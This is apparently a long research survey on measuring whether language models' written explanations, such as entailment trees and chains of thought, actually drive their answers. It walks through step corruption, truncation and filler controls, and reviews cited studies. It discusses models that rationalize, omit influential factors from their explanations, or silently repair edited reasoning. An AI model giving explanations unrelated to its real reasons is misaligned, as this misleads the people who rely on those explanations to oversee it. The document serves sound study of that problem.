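On the ambiguous questions from Turpin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. Each test used only 30 questions and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these scores don't establish which model is more faithful.

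One medical question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of its explanations cited it. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 almost always declined to choose, citing the question's ambiguity. Without the mention of wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help, though the question was no less ambiguous. The men's wealth had probably triggered the models' safety training, but their explanations didn't mention this.

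A model can score well overall even when its explanations omit an influential factor. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question because its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect on its answers. They almost never cited wealth, though its effect was nearly as large.

These methods look for influences that an explanation leaves out. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tests a reason the model did give. Small open models chose among several films or people, each described in a short profile, then named an option they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't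 have this effect.

Across three models choosing among four options, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The difference wasn't statistically significant for the same models with six options, or for three other models. With six options, an irrelevant sentence drew more choices to the rejected option when added to it than the same sentence drew to an option the model hadn't mentioned. This was the strongest result, and it had nothing to do with the stated reason. Which rival a model mentions may therefore reveal more about its decision than the reason it gives for rejecting that rival.

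About 32% of the specific complaints were also false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A false complaint could still have influenced the model, just as an invalid tree led Entailer to a wrong answer. Rastogi's test can't check those cases, since the fact is already in the profile.

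## How to corrupt or remove steps and read the result

When an experimenter changes the question, the model writes both a new tree and a new answer, and the answer may have come straight from the question rather than from the tree. Step corruption avoids this problem by keeping the question the same and changing the tree. Most published versions of the test use chains of thought. Somov and colleagues use rubrics and program traces, which are the closest to trees. Their procedure, adapted to trees, has seven steps.

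1. Ask the question without a tree and record the answer.
2. Ask for a tree followed by an answer, and record both.
3. Choose a node, which can be a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the root.
4. Edit the node, delete it, or cut the tree off at that point (truncation).
5. Either have the model rewrite everything above the node or keep the old text there. "Above" means closer to the root, which is the later text if the model writes the leaves first.
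6. Have the model answer again from the altered tree.
7. Compare the new answer with the old one and with the answer that the altered tree implies.

In step 6, the altered tree has to go where the model's own text would be. Somov and colleagues put the edited structure at the start of the model's reply, end it with the words "Final grade", and let the model continue. In one run, they changed one rubric entry, and the model then lowered a student's grade from 7 points to 6.

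Companies that sell access to closed models often prevent users from editing a model's reasoning. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tried putting the altered reasoning into the conversation instead, but the models frequently treated it as something the user had said. A model that changes its answer under those conditions may only be agreeing with the user.

### Choosing the node and the edit

Suppose the model gets the airport question without its three facts and writes the runway tree from its own knowledge. Leaving out the facts matters because the model could otherwise compare an edited premise with the original.

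Editing a premise tests the whole path from that leaf to the root. Editing an intermediate conclusion tests only the steps above it, and the edited conclusion conflicts with the premises below it, which the model can still read. Editing the root tests very little, because the model may pick the option stated in the root.

| Change to the runway tree | Answer the altered tree supports |
|---|---|
| Reword premise 1 as "Airplanes use runways as pathways" | More runways |
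| Delete premise 2 | More runways |
| Reverse premise 3, so that more pathways mean more congestion | Not more runways, but no particular alternative |
| Replace premise 3 with "As passengers get more flight information, traffic congestion in the area usually decreases" | Flight information for passengers |
| Cut the tree off after the intermediate conclusion | None, although the remaining text is all about runways |

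The first two changes are controls. The fourth is more informative than the third because it implies a specific new answer, while the third only breaks a step. If the model switches its answer to flight information after the fourth change, the new premise probably caused the switch. If it switches to feedback for pilots after the third, the edit may only have confused it. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses edits that only break a step, by replacing it with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject. Han and colleagues require the inserted reasoning to oppose the model's original answer, because otherwise an unchanged answer would be ambiguous.

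Even with a specific edit, the model must be able to work out what the altered tree implies. Somov and colleagues warn that a model may give the wrong grade because it added up the rubric badly, not because it ignored the rubric. For the airport question, the experimenter can check this ability by showing the model only the four options and a root about flight information, then asking which option fits.

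Answers that match neither the original answer nor the one implied by the altered steps also need a closer look. Lanham and colleagues had a language model write mistakes into the reasoning, and in one example the altered reasoning arrived at 6%, which was not an option. The model being tested chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the nearest option, but the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly nearer.

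### Rewriting the rest of the tree or keeping it

If the experimenter replaces premise 3 but keeps the old root, the tree still ends with the statement that more runways reduce congestion. A model that takes its answer from the root and a model that ignores the tree will both answer "more runways".

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested a small model on school math problems. Corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered the model's accuracy by 76 percentage points when the reasoning ended with the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia had removed the answer. Garcia therefore recommends checking where the text states the answer and corrupting each part of the reasoning in turn. In an entailment tree, the root needs the most attention because it states the answer. The experimenter can remove the root or have the model write a new one.

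Having the model rewrite everything above the edited node removes the old root, but it also lets the model repair the error. If the model picks its words partly at random, the answer may also change by chance, so the experimenter should also have the model rewrite the tree from the same point without the edit and measure how often the answer changes.

Keeping the old text can also hide a premise's effect on the answer. Premise 1 affects the answer through the intermediate conclusion that an airport runway is a pathway. If that conclusion stays in place, corrupting premise 1 may change nothing, even though the model needed the premise to write the conclusion. Swaroop and colleagues say that scores are typically higher when the model rewrites the later steps, as was the case in 15 of the 18 comparisons they report.

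Truncation adds no false or unfamiliar text, but it tests everything above the cut at once. If the model still answers "more runways" after reading only the intermediate conclusion, it may have already known the answer or guessed it from the mention of runways.

### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is whether the answer changes. A more sensitive one is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer, which Swaroop and colleagues use:

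s = log p(a | q, T) − log p(a | q, T′).

Here q is the question, T the original tree, T′ the altered tree and a the original answer. If the probability of "more runways" falls from 0.90 to 0.60, s is about 0.41 (using natural logarithms), even though the model still answers "more runways".

The drop doesn't show where the lost probability went, and nonsense can cause one too. When Swaroop and colleagues selected examples for training, they discarded those with scores above 8, a roughly 3,000-fold fall in probability, because the text was usually incoherent. If the edit implies a specific new answer a′, the experimenter can also compute

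log p(a′ | q, T′) − log p(a′ | q, T).

If flight information rises from 0.02 to 0.35, this second score is about 2.86. The model has moved much closer to the implied answer but has not chosen it.

### Controls

The most important control is the answer from step 1, which the model gave without a tree. Garcia requires accuracy to be clearly higher with the reasoning than with the question alone. Otherwise, a model whose answer stays the same after every edit may be answering from the question alone, and the test can't show which steps matter.

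Rewording a node without changing its meaning shows whether the model's answer depends on the wording. Lanham and colleagues had a language model do the rewording without seeing the question, so that it wouldn't steer the text toward a correct answer. They reworded only the beginning of the reasoning and had the original model write the rest, because the last sentences almost always stated the answer.

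Edits to irrelevant nodes show how often any disturbance changes the answer. Premise 2 of the runway tree is suitable because the argument barely needs it. Adding a sentence about melting ice would be a worse control because it stands out, and "Airports have terminals for passengers" would be a fairer addition. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four models that one step of their reasoning had changed and asked them to find it. On one set of exam questions, the models found irrelevant added steps 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but reworded or deleted steps less than 10% of the time.

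It also helps to try the test on a model that should fail it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how to train one by including the correct answer in each prompt and asking for plausible reasoning that leads to it. If the test shows that such a model depends heavily on its reasoning even when the prompt contains the answer, the test may be measuring something other than that dependence.

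### A worked example with 100 trees

Suppose an experimenter collects 100 trees that led to correct answers, changes one premise in each so that the tree implies a specific wrong answer, and has the model rewrite everything above that premise. The number of trees is invented.

| After the edit | All trees | Question answered correctly without a tree | Question answered wrongly without a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
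| Switched to the implied answer | 46 | 20 | 26 |
| Kept the old answer | 41 | 33 | 8 |
| Moved elsewhere | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Rewording the premises while keeping their meaning changes 5 answers. Editing irrelevant premises changes 8, and 2 of those move to the answer that the real edit implied. Random disturbance therefore explains few of the 46 switches, but it could explain about half of the 13 answers that moved elsewhere.

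The 41% of trees whose answers survived the edit may not all have been rationalizations. In 33 of those 41 cases, the model can answer correctly without a tree, so it may have ignored the tree from the start, or it may have used the tree and reached the answer another way when the tree failed. In the other 8 cases, the model needed some written reasoning to answer correctly (unless it was lucky), yet it kept its answer after the edit. The experimenter should read the rewritten steps in those 8 trees to see whether the model corrected the false premise.

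The difference between the last two columns is more informative than the total. The model kept its answer for 55% of the questions it could answer without a tree, but for only 20% of the others. We would expect this if it relied on the tree mainly for questions it could not otherwise answer.

The figure of 60 correct answers without a tree exaggerates the tree's usefulness, because the experimenter started with trees that had led to correct answers. Even if trees made no difference, some of those answers would be wrong on a second attempt. A fair estimate of the tree's usefulness has to include the questions the model got wrong with a tree.

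### Why an unchanged answer doesn't prove rationalization

**A second proof.** Removing a cause may leave its effect in place. In a standard example from the philosophy of causation, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) repeats, Jim is stabbed and poisoned, and dies. If the stabbing killed him before the poison could work, the poison would still have killed him without the stabbing. Similarly, a model may take its answer from the runway tree but have a second argument available, such as that airplanes wait when a runway is busy and more runways mean less waiting, so it may give the same answer after a step is removed.

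Long chains of thought often contain redundant steps. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90% of steps could be removed one at a time without changing the answer that a judge model drew from the rest. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also tests steps by removing them, and acknowledges that if a model reasoned through several routes, its steps would look decorative.

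The usual remedy is to disable the second route and then test the first. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, test each step s twice, once with the earlier steps C intact and once with corrupted versions C′. If s′ is the corrupted step and a the original answer, the two effects are

necessity = p(a | C, s) − p(a | C, s′)

sufficiency = p(a | C′, s) − p(a | C′, s′).

Their "True-Thinking Score" is the average of the two absolute values. Suppose the model writes the argument about waiting airplanes before premise 3. Corrupting premise 3 alone might lower the probability of "more runways" from 0.95 to 0.93, so its necessity is 0.02. If the earlier steps are already corrupted, corrupting premise 3 might lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.30, so its sufficiency is 0.40. The score is 0.21, but the separate values are more informative because together they suggest that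 premise 3 is a backup, which matters mainly when the earlier steps are corrupted.

Zhao and colleagues corrupt steps by slightly changing the numbers in them, so a tree about runways would need a different kind of edit. Editing the text also cannot disable a route to the answer that the model never writes down, which requires intervening on the model's internal activity.

A model may reject a corrupted step because of its background knowledge. For example, a model that knows something about airports has good reason to doubt that telling passengers more about their flights relieves air traffic congestion. If it rejects that premise and keeps its answer, the original tree may still have produced the original answer. Invented worlds like Charlie's reduce this problem, but only if the model can't look up the original facts.

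Another option is to tell the model to trust the tree. Somov and colleagues told the model that the structure might have changed and that it took priority over the question and, in the strongest version, over common sense as well. But a model that then follows the edit may only be obeying the instruction.

A model can also correct an error. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed a number in correct solutions to math problems, had models continue from there, and read the results by hand. Some models pointed out the mistake, while others reached the right answer without mentioning it.

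All three models tested recovered from a wrong number more often when it was off by 101 than by 1. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number had already appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. An experimenter can therefore make repair less likely by choosing a small, believable error and repeating it wherever the altered statement appears.

If the model repairs a step openly, for example by writing that premise 3 is wrong and replacing it, the corrected tree still supports the answer. After a silent repair, the tree supports one answer and the model gives another. Yee and colleagues call open recovery "faithful", meaning that the text gives a reasonable argument for the conclusion, which is closer to validity. Han and colleagues also distinguish open changes of position from silent ones, but they require the inserted reasoning to change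 the position taken in either the model's later reasoning or its answer. By that definition, a model fails the test if it openly rejects a bad argument and returns to its original answer, which seems too harsh.

The content of a deleted step can also return later in the text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) handle this by having the model rewrite the passage until the content stays out, then measuring the effect on the answer. They also found that inserting sentences the model would not have written itself often had small and unstable effects. Instead, they sample many candidates for the next sentence from the model and choose one with the desired meaning. For the airport question, the experimenter would sample replacements for premise 3 until one pointed away from runways, which may never happen if the model is certain of its answer.

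Models rarely mention that someone has altered their text. Those that Napa and colleagues tested were usually little better than chance at detecting changes, even with a warning. But a model that doesn't mention an edit may still have repaired it, since Yee and colleagues saw models correct errors without mentioning them.

### Why a changed answer doesn't prove that the original tree did the work

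In the worked example, 46 answers followed the edited trees, but some of the original trees could still have been rationalizations. A model might choose "more runways" immediately, write a tree to support it, and then change its answer to match an altered tree about flight information. The experiment shows how the model responds to the altered tree, which may differ from how it produced the first answer.

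*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) makes a similar distinction between contextual faithfulness, which is about how changing the text affects the answer, and parametric faithfulness, which is about whether the written steps match reasoning stored in the model's parameters. Step corruption measures only contextual faithfulness.

Garcia tested whether models defer to a stated answer by adding a wrong final answer to correct reasoning. Most of the smaller models usually adopted the wrong answer, but the largest hardly ever did. Garcia's other tests suggested that models rarely settled on an answer early while writing their own reasoning, so how a model responds to finished reasoning is a poor guide to how it writes reasoning.

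Reasoning can also influence a model that didn't write it. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) studies how one model's chain of thought helps another to answer, and cautions that this help isn't evidence of a faithful explanation. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes a way to measure the harm this influence can do. The method starts the model's reasoning with an unhelpful thought, lets the model continue, and compares its performance with and without the thought.

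To control for deference, an experimenter can give the model a tree that another model wrote in support of a wrong answer. Suppose 18 answers switch when this is done for the 60 questions in the worked example that the model can answer without a tree. The 20 switches on these questions after edits to the model's own trees would then be weak evidence that it had relied on those trees, since it follows the other model's trees almost as often. The 26 switches on questions it couldn't answer alone are better evidence, because the model had no correct answer to rationalize before it began to write. But it could still have reached the answer by some other route while writing and then deferred to the edited tree.

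## What step-corruption experiments have found

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran the experiments that most later studies build on. They collected 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tests, then altered the chains in four ways. Most chains had three to six sentences, closer in size to an entailment tree than to the long reasoning that newer models write.

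- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They had another language model write a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.
- They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots.

Two experiments, one that cut the reasoning chain short and one that added mistakes to it, measured how often the answer stayed the same. Each experiment's score is the area over the curve of those results, which is roughly the average share of answers that changed. A score near 0 means the answer hardly depended on the chain.

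| Test | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
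| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The lowest scores are on school science, the subject of EntailmentBank. But the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without reasoning, so cutting the chain could have changed few of those answers, whether or not the model used the chain when it had one. The result shows that the model didn't need its reasoning on these questions, but it is weaker evidence that the model ignored it.

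A gain in accuracy does not show how much the answers depend on the reasoning. On LogiQA, chain-of-thought reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other test except algebra. The reasoning apparently changed many answers, but corrected about as many as it made wrong.

Adding mistakes to the chain changed more answers than cutting it short did on all eight tests. Some of the difference may come from random variation when the model rewrote the rest of the chain. The rewording experiment could have measured this, but Lanham and colleagues report only that accuracy stayed about the same after rewording, which can happen even if many individual answers change.

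Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, measuring only how often a model's answer with a full chain differed from its answer with none. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the answer depended less on the chain as the models got larger or the sums got easier. They suggest that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer the question, and that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

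### Later results on difficulty and reasoning models

Later work also supports the effect of difficulty. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong.

| Model | School math | Academic subjects | Hard reasoning tasks |
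|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy before any edits was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% on the three sets, so it followed errors more often on the sets where it was less accurate. The pattern also appears within the academic subjects, which all used the same format and kinds of edit. Gemma's error rate ranged across them from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

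These figures count any wrong answer, including ones that the altered step didn't imply. Two people read a random sample of Gemma's continuations and judged that the model had followed the error in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. They found 15% for academic subjects and none for school math, so the trend remains but is less steep.

The kind of edit matters more than Jia and Mu's estimate suggests. They attribute less than 1% of the variation they could explain to it, and almost all to difficulty. But on difficult arithmetic, changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while inserting a false assertion did so 18.6% of the time. On counting and logic tasks, where the altered numbers were often irrelevant to the problem, changing them had less effect than inserting text. Someone who edits an entailment tree can therefore get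 a low score by choosing edits that don't change anything the argument depends on.

The study also shows that silent repair is hard to tell from open repair automatically. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the continuations that recovered the right answer. It labeled from 4% to 89% of them as silent, depending on the wording of its instructions. Two human annotators, using written definitions to label 500 continuations, agreed 97% of the time.

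DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only one of the three models trained for long reasoning, followed far fewer of the inserted errors than the other two. Jia and Mu attribute this to its habit of checking its own work. But they edited steps the model wrote after its long reasoning, so it may already have worked out the answer. An entailment tree in a final response would usually also come after such reasoning.

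Han and colleagues inserted a flawed argument, written by OpenAI's o3, at the start of 12 open models' long reasoning on 7,186 problems. They classified 49.7% of the outputs they could evaluate as unfaithful. Most of these failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, as when a model dropped the flawed argument without explaining why. Less often, the insertion changed neither the reasoning nor the answer, so 49.7% is not the share of answers that ignored the reasoning.

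Larger models were not consistently more faithful in Han and colleagues' results. The share of faithful outputs rose from 42% to 73% between the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, but fell from 32% to 27.5% between the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss. These results differ from Lanham and colleagues' partly because Han and colleagues also require consistency, which more capable models may achieve more often.

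The effect of an edit also depends on where it falls in a long chain. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point at which a shortened chain already gives the final answer. Corrupting numbers before that point did the most damage to gpt-oss-20b's answers on competition math. Later steps had little influence, even when the text appeared to question or recheck the answer.

### Deleting a step and corrupting it

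Deleting a step and corrupting it can give opposite impressions. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compares the two on Gemma-4-E2B, a small model, by removing or falsifying one intermediate number in a chain of thought.

| Position of the number | Right answer after deletion | Right answer after corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Late | 97.9% | 34.5% |

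The model almost always recovers when a number in a late step is deleted, but it usually fails when the number is replaced with a wrong one. It evidently uses the number when it is present, even though deletion alone would make the number look unnecessary. The model's output identified the corrupted number only 34% of the time.

The effect of rewording a step can be hard to distinguish from the effect of deleting it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes four ways of disrupting a single step in a model's reasoning, including deleting it, replacing it with filler and paraphrasing it. The outcomes were highly correlated, probably because the rest of the chain contained enough information to recover the answer. If paraphrasing a step does about as much as deleting it, the experiment provides little evidence about that step's content.

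*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) tests a procedure in which a model works through fixed steps to reconcile retrieved documents with what it already knows. Cutting the procedure off after its second step lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%, below the 44.7% that models averaged with no documents. This probably happened because the cut left the model partway through a format it could no longer complete. Cutting off an entailment tree in the middle of a step could have the same effect.

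### Filler text

Filler dots didn't improve accuracy on any of Lanham and colleagues' eight tests, but filler sometimes helps newer models. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler raised accuracy by up to 12.4 percentage points on MMLU and ARC, which Lanham and colleagues also used, with larger gains for smaller models. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), fifty counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on questions that ask for the sum of two facts, and fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's from 21.1% to 24.1%. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer.

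The effect of filler text depends heavily on the task and the kind of filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a large Qwen3 model on three synthetic tasks. Every kind of filler helped it count variables, and none helped with arithmetic. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, but lists of animals or colors cut it to almost zero.

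A tree could help a model by giving it room for more computation before it answers, regardless of what the tree's sentences mean. Comparing answers with and without a tree can't rule this out, and neither can truncation, which removes that room along with the content. Replacing the tree with filler of the same length is a better comparison, provided the experimenter tries several kinds of filler. Corrupting a premise avoids the problem because the tree stays about the same length.

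### Tests on rubrics, checklists, queries and code traces

Somov and colleagues come closest to testing entailment trees. They gave 12 open models four tasks in which the model fills in a structure and then states a decision that a fixed rule can compute from that structure.

| Task | Structure | Edit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 6 to 8 rubric entries, each true or false | Flip entries | A grade |
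| Fact-checking | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 sub-questions | Flip answers | Supported or refuted |
| Table facts | A query to run on a table | Swap columns or operators | True or false |
| Code | The values of variables at each of 3 to 15 steps | Change a value | The function's output |

The researchers introduced an error if the model's structure was correct (a *counterfactual* edit) and fixed the structure if it was wrong (a *correction*). In one code example, a function adds 1 to its input to get y, then doubles y. For an input of 3, the model correctly wrote that y = 4 and that the output was 8. The edit changed y to 7, so the output should become 14. The model could still see the function and the input.

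Let m be the structure the model wrote, y its decision, m* the edited structure, y* the new decision, and C the rule that computes a decision from a structure. The three measures are

F_ID = share of cases where C(m) = y

F_OOD = share of cases where C(m*) = y*

F_Strong = share of cases where both are true.

F_ID (in distribution) measures agreement between the answer and the proof before any edit, and F_OOD (out of distribution) measures the same agreement afterward. Somov and colleagues report that F_Strong averaged 18 to 23 percentage points below F_ID on chemistry, fact-checking and code, with a smaller gap on table facts. They conclude that these structures influence the decision as context but don't reliably cause it.

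### How much of the gap comes from the measure

F_Strong requires two successes, so it can never exceed F_ID, and ordinary errors will push it lower. On chemistry, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave a grade that matched the rubric in 83% of cases both before and after the edit, so the edit had made it no less likely to follow the rubric. F_Strong was still 13 points lower, at 70%, which is close to the 69% expected if the two successes were unrelated.

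F_OOD is the fairer comparison. These are the averages for all 12 models, calculated from the published results.

| Task | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | F_ID minus F_Strong | F_ID minus F_OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points | 6 points |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points | 15 points |
| Table facts | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points | −19 points |
| Code | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points | 16 points |

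(The published range of 18 to 23 points seems to leave out Qwen3-235B, which is why two of the gaps here are slightly larger.)

On chemistry, two thirds of the gap disappears. On table facts, models followed the edited query more often than their own. This probably reflects the quality of the queries more than faithfulness, since the edited queries were all based on correct ones, while the models' own were often wrong and may have been malformed. Table facts and fact-checking also have only two possible decisions, so a model guessing at random would match the edited structure about half the time. Average scores of 48% and 55% are therefore little evidence that models followed the edits, although some models scored much higher.

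On the code tasks, Qwen-3 32B's answers matched its own traces 66% of the time but matched the edited traces only 27% of the time, and its F_Strong was 24%. For Qwen3-235B, agreement fell from 74% to 17%. These models can often work out a function's output from the code itself, so they need the trace less, as Lanham and colleagues would predict. Falsifying a correct trace also makes it conflict with the code, which gives a capable model a good reason to reject it. Either way, an overseer who changed a step in such a trace couldn't count on the answer changing with it.

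Accuracy without any structure is evidence for the same conclusion. On fact-checking, models averaged 82% with no checklist and 59% when they had to fill one in, so they could reach the verdict without it. On chemistry, where the grade is a sum of rubric entries, they got only 27% right without filling in the rubric. Of the three tasks with a positive gap, chemistry was the one where the edits made the least difference to agreement.

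Qwen3-235B's fact-checking result should be set aside. The model scored 45% before the edit and 12% after it, but with stronger instructions its accuracy on this two-way decision fell to 0%, which suggests that the scoring program couldn't read its replies.

Six of the 12 models belong to the Qwen-3 family, and Somov and colleagues switched off its built-in reasoning mode to make the comparison fair. The results therefore describe models that go straight from the structure to the decision. A model that reasons before deciding could apply the rule more accurately, or could detect that the structure conflicts with the question and override it. All 12 models are also much less capable than today's best.

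### Corrections and counterfactual edits

Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The difference was clearest on chemistry and table facts and smallest on fact-checking. Somov and colleagues conclude that editing a structure can disrupt a right answer more easily than repair a wrong one. If so, a teacher who corrects a rubric can't count on the grade changing to match.

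But the counterfactual edits were made to questions where the model's structure was right, and the corrections to questions where it was wrong. The second group of questions is probably harder, so the model might have followed any edit less often there.

In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with several dependent steps, then changed an intermediate value and checked whether the model reached the new correct answer. GLM-5.3 did so in 50.7% of all cases, but in 58.1% of those where it had answered the original problem correctly. That implies about 43% for the problems it had got wrong, even though the edits were of the same kind. Pan and Pan presented each edited problem as a new task, so their experiment measures whether a model can work with a changed value, not whether it relies on an earlier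 chain. It still shows that the choice of questions can produce a difference that looks like an effect of the edit. Jia and Mu kept only chains with correct answers, so the same caution applies to their results.

### Instructions, an external tool and training

Somov and colleagues tried three ways to make models follow the edited structure. The simplest was to instruct the models to give it priority. They describe the gains as limited and inconsistent, which is accurate for the two models they discuss. Under the strongest wording, F_Strong for Qwen-3 8B rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry and fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. The full results show larger gains for some larger models. On fact-checking, F_Strong rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1 70B, so these models were able to follow the checklist more often than they did by default.

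In the second approach, an external program, rather than the model, computed the decision from the model's structure. The gap between F_ID and F_Strong then fell below 3 points in most cases. The exceptions were mainly small models on chemistry, such as Gemma-2 2B, which still had a gap of 26 points.

Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, but for code they conclude that the tool blocked a shortcut from the function to the answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations. With the tool, the model only has to copy the structure correctly, so it no longer does the calculation or has the opportunity to bypass it. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because Qwen-3 8B's original gap on fact-checking is 63 points in the discussion of the tool but 41 in the main results.

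Accuracy fell when the program made the decision, from an average of 49% to 28% on table facts and from 40% to 30% on code. One likely reason is that some of the earlier right answers had come with wrong structures, and the program computed wrong answers from those structures.

The third approach, preference optimization, trained models on pairs of responses to favor the one that followed the edited structure over the one that kept the old answer. For Qwen-3 8B, F_Strong rose from 52% to 73% on chemistry and from 30% to 37% on code. On fact-checking, accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and F_ID from 72% to 93%, but F_Strong fell from 31% to 29%. An overseer who checked only whether the answers were right and agreed with the checklists would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was no better at following an edited checklist.

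### Entailment trees and logical proofs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have corrupted the nodes of entailment trees and measured whether the answers changed to match. The evidence about trees is therefore indirect, and few corruption experiments have tested logical reasoning of any kind.

Han and colleagues' tests include 1,107 logic problems, some from PrOntoQA, a set of small worlds with invented rules. On average, 58% of the outputs on the logic problems met their definition of faithfulness, compared with 28% for math and 24% for code. The rate ranged from 8.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 88.6% for Qwen3-32B. But the inserted arguments were whole passages written by another model, so the results don't show how a model responds to a changed step in its own proof.

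Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, had models label each reasoning step with the earlier steps it depended on, which produces a graph much like an entailment tree. In one experiment, they showed a model the most typical of its own arguments for a question and forbade it to reuse any of the steps or conclusions. The more capable models kept their accuracy by finding other arguments. This is direct evidence that, in practice, models can reach an answer by a second proof when the first is unavailable.

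*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a model following an altered structure. The model receives facts about which variables are correlated and which are independent, and has to decide whether a causal claim must be true. It first writes a graph that summarizes every causal arrangement consistent with the facts, then checks the claim against the graph. When the researchers hid the facts and replaced the graph with a valid one that implied the opposite answer, Qwen3.5-27B switched to that answer in 90% of cases.

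That is far above most of the scores in Somov and colleagues' experiments, but hiding the facts left the model with no other basis for its answer. The experiment shows that the model can draw the right conclusion from a graph, but not that it relies on the graph when the facts are still in view, as they usually are when a model writes an entailment tree for a question it has just read.

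## Testing whether the answer was settled before the explanation

Step corruption can't rule out that a model chose its answer before it wrote the first premise. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can look for an answer there before the model writes that premise.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or part of one), every layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, that later layers can use when processing that token and the ones after it. If a model has already settled on "more runways" by the end of the airport question, its activations there may differ in some regular way from those that precede the answer "flight information for passengers".

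A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts the coming answer from an activation. For yes-or-no questions, a researcher can build one by averaging the activations that preceded "yes" answers, doing the same for "no" answers, and subtracting:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The more closely a new activation points in the direction w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and a perfect probe scores 1.

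A probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Steering* tests whether it does by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes (x′ = x + αw) and checking whether the answer changes. *Activation patching* is a more specific test. The experimenter runs the model on two versions of a problem, copies the activations for one stated step from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first run now ends in the second run's answer.

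### Reading and changing a pre-committed answer

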